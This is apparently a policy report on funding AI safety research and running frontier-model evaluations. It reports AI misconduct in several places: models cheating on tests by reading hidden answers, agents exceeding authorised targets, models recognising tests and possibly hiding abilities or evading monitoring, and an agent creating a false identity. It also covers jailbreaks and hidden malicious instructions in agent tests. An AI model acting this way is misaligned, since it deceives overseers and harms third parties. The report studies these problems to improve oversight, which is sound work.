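Song and colleagues call some topics "areas of mutual interest", where developers, and even rival states, would gain by sharing what they learn. Boeing and Airbus already share safety information. But developers that are willing to share their findings may not be willing to pay for the research.

Companies have commercial reasons to stop their models from inventing facts and to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. They have much less reason to study problems that involve their competitors' products. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes failures that appear only when many AI agents interact, such as collusion, conflict and new security holes. One company can run a thousand copies of its own agent, but agents in a real market will come from several companies.

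A company is also unlikely to pay for research that could embarrass it, such as a study of whether the test it used to clear its last model misses the danger it is meant to detect. And it will usually avoid theory that might not prove useful for ten years, if ever.

The panel can only estimate how neglected a problem is, because much of the relevant work happens inside companies. It could improve the estimate with little effort by asking each developer, in confidence, whether it has a team on the problem. A yes or no is enough to prevent some duplication and reveals little about the developer's work.

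### Safety work that mainly improves capabilities

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human ratings partly as safety work, and it later helped turn language models into commercial products. A shared fund that pays for similar work may therefore subsidise AI companies and speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safer.

A grant panel could put two questions to every proposal:

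1. Would a developer with no interest in safety pay for this work?
2. Would the result reduce a named risk even in a model that became no more capable?

If the first answer is no and the second is yes, the panel can consider the proposal on its merits. If the second answer is no, the panel should reject the proposal, even if it is described as safety research. If both answers are yes, the panel should try to fund only the safety part.

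One grant described in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* is a hard case. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, which should make the outcome of training easier to predict and so perhaps easier to steer towards safer models. They will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. Any developer would pay for faster training, but more predictable training would be valuable even if the model gained no new abilities.

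The panel could fund the steering experiments and leave the speed experiments to industry. It would still be justified in showing that the new method is about as fast as the old one, since no company will adopt a safer optimiser that is much slower. But this doesn't justify spending public money to make training as fast as possible.

The panel should check again at the end of each grant. Grantees could report how much their method changed a model's general abilities and how much it improved safety.

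### Splitting a budget

Suppose the panel has $12 million and three problems left. It scores each problem's importance out of 10 and its neglect from 1 (a crowded field) to 5 (almost nobody works on it). It then estimates the chance that the funded work will succeed, multiplies the three numbers, and divides the money in proportion to the products. All the figures are invented.

| Problem | Importance | Neglect | Chance of success | Score | Money | Money if the chance of detecting hidden goals is 0.4 |
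|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how much a model helps someone make a pathogen | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 12 | $6m | $4.5m |
| Detecting a model that hides its goals | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 8 | $4m | $6m |
| Making models resist jailbreaks | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | $2m | $1.5m |

The scores add up to 24, so each point is worth $500,000. The weakest estimate is the 0.2 for detecting hidden goals, since a sensible panellist could just as easily have said 0.4. Doubling it raises that problem's score to 16 and the total to 32. Hidden goals then overtake pathogens as the largest item, and funding for the other two problems falls by a quarter.

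Doubling the neglect score would have had the same effect, because the panel multiplies the numbers. If a problem has a share *s* of the budget, doubling one of its estimates raises that share to 2*s*/(1 + *s*), an increase of at most about 17 per cent of the whole budget. If the panel had given everything to the problem with the highest score, the same change would have moved all $12 million. That is a strong reason to split the money when estimates are this rough.

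A proportional split is best if each doubling of a problem's budget adds the same amount of progress. It works badly when a project has a minimum cost. If a proper pathogen study costs $5 million, the $4.5 million in the last column may buy nothing useful.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, uses a more elaborate method. Each reviewer estimates how valuable additional money would be for each application, and an algorithm lets the reviewers take turns handing out funds based on these estimates. They discuss the outcome, change their estimates and run it again. This takes more of the reviewers' time, but one reviewer who sees promise in an odd project can still get it some money, whereas averaging the scores might have left it unfunded.

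### Ways of paying

How the body pays for research should depend on how precisely it can describe what it wants. If it wants a 300-question test of virology knowledge, it can sign a contract for one and refuse to pay for anything less. Nobody can write such a contract for a discovery. An open grant suits discovery better because applicants bring ideas that the body's own staff did not have, but the body bears the cost if an idea fails.

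In practice, grants often include terms typical of contracts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that awards up to £200,000 and pays monthly in arrears, once grantees have reported on their milestones. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) allow the non-profit to pay for longer or more expensive projects in instalments as researchers complete each stage. Paying in arrears protects the funder's money but is hard on a small charity that has to pay salaries first. The UK institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances.

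Prize entrants pay for their own failed attempts. Prizes work when judges can recognise success quickly, as with bug bounties, in which developers reward users who find vulnerabilities. A coordinating body could offer a prize to anyone who breaks its evaluations, but a prize for making superintelligence safe would not be sensible because the judges would have no way to tell who had won.

An in-house team has to be paid even when it has no good problem to work on, but it can start on a new one within a week, while a grant competition takes months.

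Shared computing time helps researchers who have ideas and staff but cannot afford the chips. The UK institute's Alignment Project included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. Credits probably cost a cloud company less to give than the same amount of cash, so a coordinating body may find them easier to raise, but research groups still need money to pay the staff who use them.

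A sensible body would use most of these methods. It would contract out tests and replications, give grants for open questions, employ a small team of its own, and provide computing time for all of this work.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the AI Safety Fund at $12 million. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. According to *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund approached these researchers itself and paid only for work on models that companies had already deployed. The second round gave just over $5.2 million to 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research's work on monitors for scheming AI agents and Morgan State University's comparison of people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI. Less than $3 million remains,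 before running costs, and the Forum intends to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biosecurity, limited each project to one year and $600,000. Reviewers were to judge impact, feasibility, relevance, plans for peer review, the team's qualifications, ethics, equity and open access to the results. Applicants had to discuss existing research, but no criterion covered whether the work would happen without the grant. The UK's Challenge Fund asks for research that would not otherwise occur, and a coordinating body should copy that rule.

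The fund was also slow to award money for testing frontier models. Biosecurity proposals were due in January 2025, and the Forum awarded the grants ten months later, in November.

The bigger problem is that the Forum, the companies' own organisation, now awards the fund's money for independent research on their models. The fund promised that criticism of its funders would not count against an applicant, and that promise was easier to believe when an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum's board consists of executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nothing suggests that they have interfered.

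SecureBio used its grant from the fund to build the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot virus experiments. The test has 322 questions with original photographs and microscope images, and is available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights, another grantee, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts for a similar test on bacteria, but at the end of 2025 the dataset and its papers were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would help an attacker.

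### The Alignment Project

*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The UK institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and went to mathematicians, economists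 and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. Some supported work that would have been difficult under a one-year limit.

Helping applicants before judging them is a good idea, particularly for newcomers who know their own field better than they know AI. But it may nudge proposals towards what the institute's staff already believe. The grants are too recent to judge by their results.

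The institute said in February that applications for another round would open in the summer. By August it said on its programme page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Such unpredictable funding is a serious weakness for a field that wants economists and mathematicians to change what they work on. A professor can work on alignment for a single grant, but a doctoral student needs to know there will be money in four years. Steady funding may be the most useful thing a coordinating body could add.

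### If AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that good researchers are scarce. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers". The researchers had built AI agents that could propose ideas and run experiments on one open problem.

In August, Anthropic released a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They gave automated researchers ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

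The score was the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model is honest in 40 per cent of test cases and a training method raises that to 85 per cent, the method has closed 75 per cent of the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure, and a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

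The agents improved the models on all ten failures. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human idea. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

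Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test their ideas and try again. They also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and human proposals closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly through possible fixes once somebody has built the tests, but weak evidence that they are better researchers than humans.

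Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the time on the chips. For failures with good tests, researchers' hours would no longer be the main limit on research.

Good tests would be scarce. When the agents trained against a single test, their improvements did not generalise. Each failure therefore needs several tests, and people still had to choose and validate them. The agents also tended to reuse familiar methods, and on flattery, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same basic technique. Somebody has to check their work too, since a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. For failures that nobody can yet measure, human judgement remains as scarce as before.

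Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an AI system works for days. Each experiment on these harder problems would be long and expensive, so computing time for them would become scarcer. A body that expected this should spend less of its budget on salaries for routine experiments and more on chips and new tests.

Access to models may be the tightest limit. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. The model trained on this data closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Even an outside group with the same agents and a large grant could not have run this experiment, because only Anthropic had the early version.

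## How an evaluation would be run, step by step

A coordinating body that runs the same evaluations on every developer's models needs a procedure that two teams can follow separately and get nearly the same result. A test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much can go wrong between the first idea and the published figure. In the test, called The Last Ones, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

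### From a fear to a threshold

Evaluators first write down the feared harm in enough detail that a test could show the fear to be wrong. "AI will help hackers" is too vague, so they might write instead that a criminal already inside a small firm's network could leave the model to carry out the rest of the attack. The International Network, now abbreviated to NAAIMES, finished its first guidance for evaluators in July 2026. Under NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), evaluators decide why they are testing before they choose a test, then define the exact ability they want to measure. France's evaluation institute recommends starting from the decision that the result will inform and asking which results would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If no result would change the decision,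 the team should test something else.

The team then needs a task that resembles the harm and can be marked reliably, but these two aims often conflict. The Last Ones is easy to mark because the model either completes each step or doesn't. But the network has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Adding a security team would make the test more realistic, but the result would then depend on how good that team was.

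The body has to set the threshold before anyone sees a score, because a developer close to a launch will have an incentive to argue for one just above its model's result. Suppose the body decides to treat a model as able to take over weak networks unless its success rate is clearly below 20 per cent. The body must also define "clearly" with a number, which determines how many attempts the test requires.

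### The harness and the budget

A language model only produces text, so it needs a *harness* to attack a network. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and stops it when the budget runs out. Changing the harness can affect a score more than switching to a better model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model has to choose what to write in its notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about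 $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

Both figures are correct. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, which suits comparison, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology news site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still impressive.

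For a safety test the higher figure usually matters more, because an attacker will use the better harness. Testers therefore have to work at *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing time. OpenAI had a strong motive to do this on ARC-AGI-3. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how researchers puzzled by Sol's low scores found two settings that tripled them. A developer has less reason to look for settings that raise its model's score on a test of cyberattacks, so the body needs its own staff to look for them.

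The token budget raises the same question. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. For the shorter tasks it uses to track progress, AISI allows only 2.5 million. This cap keeps results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, understates what the models can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they begin to fail.

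NAAIMES recommends that evaluators score every model in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. A coordinating body should do one run with a fixed harness and budget, to compare models, and another in which its staff try hard to get the best performance from each model. The second run costs more, and it may overstate a model's ability if testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks whose results they report. They should adjust prompts on separate practice tasks and record every change.

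### Marking the attempts

METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working hours, that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three marking rules.

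| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR trusts |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

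The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. An employer who wants to know how much honest programming a model can do should count cheating as failure. But if the concern is that a model could break into computers, finding a way to read the hidden tests is a relevant skill, and counting it as failure would understate the model's ability. The body should choose the rule in advance and publish the rate of cheating as a separate result. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two teams using slightly different prompts could reach different conclusions about the same model.

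Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems in which a model's fix has to pass tests the model can't see. Three experts had reviewed each problem in 2024. When progress slowed at around 80 per cent, OpenAI took 138 problems that one of its older models often failed and had at least six engineers examine each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. One problem's tests required a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned.

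The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems, so it comes to about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 81 per cent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included memorized information about when the software's makers had added the unmentioned feature. OpenAI then probed models from Anthropic, Google and its own laboratory, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. This is *contamination*, where a model's training data contain the test or its answers. Contamination raised scores and the faulty tests lowered them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

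OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but after auditing that one too, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 of the test's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. The best models had scored 80.3 per cent, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, some of which had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

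The audit of SWE-bench Verified examined problems that a model tended to fail, which works well for finding tests that reject correct answers but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones. Before a coordinating body adopts an evaluation, it should check a random sample of passes as well as failures.

### What ten attempts can show

After the first report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That looks like twice the ability. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a success rate, shows how little ten attempts can establish. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the 95 per cent interval is:

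[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

| Result | Success rates that fit it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| 30 of 100 | 22 to 40% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap a great deal. If nine successes fell at random among twenty attempts, ten for each version, the two versions would differ by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better. AISI also had results from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had never completed.

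A team would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent. At up to 100 million tokens an attempt, one comparison could use 8.4 billion tokens. Counting completed steps provides more information per attempt. Mythos Preview first averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus never finished, so a count of completed attacks would have given it the same score as a model that couldn't complete the first step. The steps are not equally hard, though, and an average of 22 doesn't give the probability of taking over the network.

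Rare successes are a bigger worry for safety, because a criminal who can try repeatedly without getting caught may not mind failing most of the time. If a model can take over a network in 10 per cent of attempts, the probability that it fails all ten attempts in a test is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, the team needs 29 attempts, the smallest *n* for which 1 − 0.9ⁿ is at least 0.95. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the team needs 299.

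The same arithmetic applies to the 20 per cent threshold. If "clearly below" means that the whole interval lies under 20 per cent, ten attempts are too few to clear a model, because even with no successes the interval extends to 28 per cent. Sixteen attempts without a success would be enough. The body should work out how many attempts it needs before it pays for the computing time.

These figures are valid only if the attempts are independent. If every attempt starts from the same bad prompt or hits the same bug in the simulated network, the team learns little more from ten attempts than from one. The team also can't learn from more attempts whether the model would succeed against a different network.

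### Testing with other countries

The International Network has tried joint testing three times. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on one model in November 2024, which the network called a "proof-of-concept" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

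The third exercise was the most ambitious. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from every member of the Network except the United States tested AI agents. Half of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave a large closed model and a smaller open-weight model 156 tasks each, in English and eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful. Others were harmless but involved a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, or were easy to carry out unsafely.

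The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, though not for the smaller model. Each task ran only once per language and model, so a gap of a few points means very little.

These pass rates combine two kinds of failure. An agent could fail by doing harm, but it could also fail some tasks by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English went wrong in execution. A clumsy agent could therefore score the same as a dangerous one, so a coordinating body should report the two kinds of failure separately.

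Two further models marked the agents' work, and human annotators marked it independently. One model's marks differed from the humans' in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient, and even classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The humans sometimes disagreed with one another about whether a task was malicious, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Some annotators gave every case a pass or a fail, while others were readier to use "not applicable". Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to mark such cases, which requires finding them first.

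In the other half of the exercise, Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models the same sets of hacking puzzles. They started from largely the same settings for both models and then changed one at a time. The choice of puzzle set had the largest effect, while rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's. This may be because the teams had left two related settings different for the two models. On the easier set, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49 per cent of the puzzles, and the other did so for 57 per cent, so the result of a single attempt would have depended largely on chance for many of them.

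In earlier tests, extra tokens brought almost no benefit beyond one million, but in 2026 Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on a longer task. If the Network had made one million the standard budget, its members would have badly underestimated the newer model. A common protocol therefore needs a set date for reviewing its settings.

The institutes in the exercise mostly divided up the work, which is less demanding than replicating each other's results. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests and sent the outputs to the other institutes for marking, so a mistake in its set-up would have affected everyone's results. To replicate The Last Ones, a second team would take the written protocol, set up its own harness, run the model again and mark the attempts before seeing the first team's score. Scores of 3 and 6 out of 10 could differ by chance, but if one team got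 0 and the other got 6, they should compare their harnesses.

The Network's July guidance would only partly help such teams. It covers automatically marked tests, mostly of what models can do, and leaves agents, safeguards and models' tendencies to other documents. NAAIMES thinks much of the advice also applies to agents, and its members plan to pay particular attention to agents in future guidance.

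### Reporting the result

A report on The Last Ones should give the exact version of the model, the harness, the token limit, the number of attempts, the interval around the success rate, the rule for handling cheating and the threshold the team chose beforehand. It should also state what the test leaves out, starting with the absence of defenders. The version matters because AISI's two results, 3 of 10 and 6 of 10, are both for a model with the same name. The harness matters even when the test hasn't changed. Epoch AI notes that it significantly upgraded its harness for *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, and a reader who misses the note could mistake a better harness for a better model.

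Members of the Network could not agree on how flexible report templates should be, according to the AI Security Institute. A short compulsory table with room for free text underneath would probably satisfy most of them. Deciding how many test questions to publish is harder, because publication helps both the people who want to check a test and the developers who might train on it.

### Keeping a test fresh

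A *held-out test* is one whose items the testers keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the body has to send the questions there, so each round gives the developer another chance to keep a copy. Tests can also become too easy without leaking. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, although some of that rise may not have been genuine. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks has only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token cap.

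A sensible remedy is to replace the oldest quarter of the test items every three months. No item then stays in use for more than a year, and three-quarters of the test is the same from one edition to the next. The body should also run an older model on each new edition and the one before it, to compare their difficulty. Suppose that model scores 60 per cent on the spring edition and 50 on the summer one. The summer edition is harder, so a new model that scores 55 on it is probably better than the old one, even though the old one scored 60 in the spring. The body can give retired items to outside researchers, who may find faults that it missed.

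This works for questions and short puzzles but would be very expensive for simulated networks, of which AISI had only two in the spring of 2026. The body could instead change each network's layout, passwords and security flaws every quarter, so that a memorised route would no longer work.

### Models that recognise a test

New questions don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested and acts differently. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English in which agents seemed aware that their surroundings were simulated. One agent was asked to create a false identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. It complied, described the task as an exercise and advised the user to run such simulations responsibly.

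That agent may have behaved worse than it would have in real life, because it thought nobody could get hurt. A model could also behave better in a test than in use, or hide an ability. This makes good behaviour and failure at a dangerous task hard to trust as results. Success is more reliable, because a model that takes over the network has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time.

This makes some good results hard to interpret. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that recognised the test would get the same score, and later models may have read about the attack in training because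 it was so widely known. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Zero cases in 50 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7 per cent.

METR found Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that notices and reports such behaviour would probably also notice worse behaviour. METR might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

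Better simulations would help a little. In the joint exercise, a fake version of GitHub, the code-sharing site, didn't accept search commands that work on the real one, and that kind of detail reveals a test. Testers can also read a model's written reasoning and report how often it mentions being tested. This takes little effort, but it works only if developers don't train their models to keep such thoughts out of the reasoning. METR credited OpenAI with not doing this.

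The most convincing check would compare a model's behaviour in tests with the developer's records of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. METR concluded that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

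## Access to unreleased models and the independence of evaluators

Few evaluators get the deep access that METR thought necessary. Most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Developers usually grant further access under private contracts, and they can influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. A coordinating body would have to negotiate the right to report findings along with access, because a company that grants one can still withhold the other.

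### What each level of access can answer

Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not help a criminal shut down a power company. Evaluators can test this through the *public interface*, the app or API that customers use, by trying to trick the model into helping. If they succeed, the claim is false, but if they fail, someone better at getting past the model's safeguards might still succeed. This access needs little security beyond a confidentiality agreement while the model is unreleased.

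An *interface without safeguards* lets evaluators measure the model's underlying ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. Suppose such a model completes the attack in 40 per cent of attempts and the public version does so in 2 per cent. The safeguards are then preventing nearly all the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and a jailbreak or a theft of the model would be very serious. But the evaluators now have a tool that a real attacker would want, so they need isolated computers, strict control of passwords, monitoring, and agreed conditions for stopping a test. In August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a review of what it expects from outside testers on all these points.

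A model that fails a test even with its safeguards removed may lack the ability or may be hiding it. Evaluators can help settle which by studying its *reasoning records*, the text it writes as it works through a problem, and its *internal states*, the numbers inside the network while it runs. METR received the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version of the model without safeguards. Developers guard reasoning records because a rival could train its own model on them. Transformer reported that in July senior US officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs. Full reasoning would probably help a copier more than answers alone.

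*Training information* includes the training data, the behaviour that training rewarded, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Evaluators could use it to find out whether the developer had trained the model on their power-company test or accidentally rewarded it for concealing what it was doing. This information is so valuable to competitors that evaluators will usually have to study it on the developer's own machines.

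Finally, an *embedded evaluator* has standing access inside the company, similar to an employee's. Only an embedded evaluator has much chance of learning that the company's own staff saw the model attack a simulated power company in March and that managers released it in April anyway. Embedded evaluators can also examine models that the company uses internally and never sells. These evaluators need the tightest security because they can see so much.

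Even working inside the company does not guarantee that evaluators learn the truth. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. They consider the first level the best current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues think the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

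Evaluators also need to keep their held-out questions secret from the developer. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers have described a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. It would help a coordinating body keep its tests usable for longer.

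### When access depends on goodwill

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April 2026. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test that final version.

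To finish testing, the institute needed only a working copy of the finished product and enough time before the launch, not training data or an office at OpenAI. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, and it could also monitor requests and ban suspicious accounts, but the public had only the company's assurance that the new safeguards worked.

A coordinating body could ask for the final version of a model at least five working days before release, and restart that period whenever the safeguards change. Developers would reasonably object that this penalises them for fixing a flaw the night before a launch. A milder rule would allow the launch but require the evaluator to publish immediately which version it had tested. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A favourable finding about one set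 of safeguards would then lapse as soon as the developer replaced them.

Evaluators have complained about short deadlines before. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests of "near final" models. The GPT-5.5 case shows the weakness in that answer, because a model's last changes may be the ones that most need checking.

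In September 2026 the UK institute lost all access to some models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them.

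A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so either the US had finished with Astra first or the policy had exceptions. A US order of June 2026 had treated access before release as voluntary. By August, however, ARI said the administration was regularly preventing releases without specifying its criteria.

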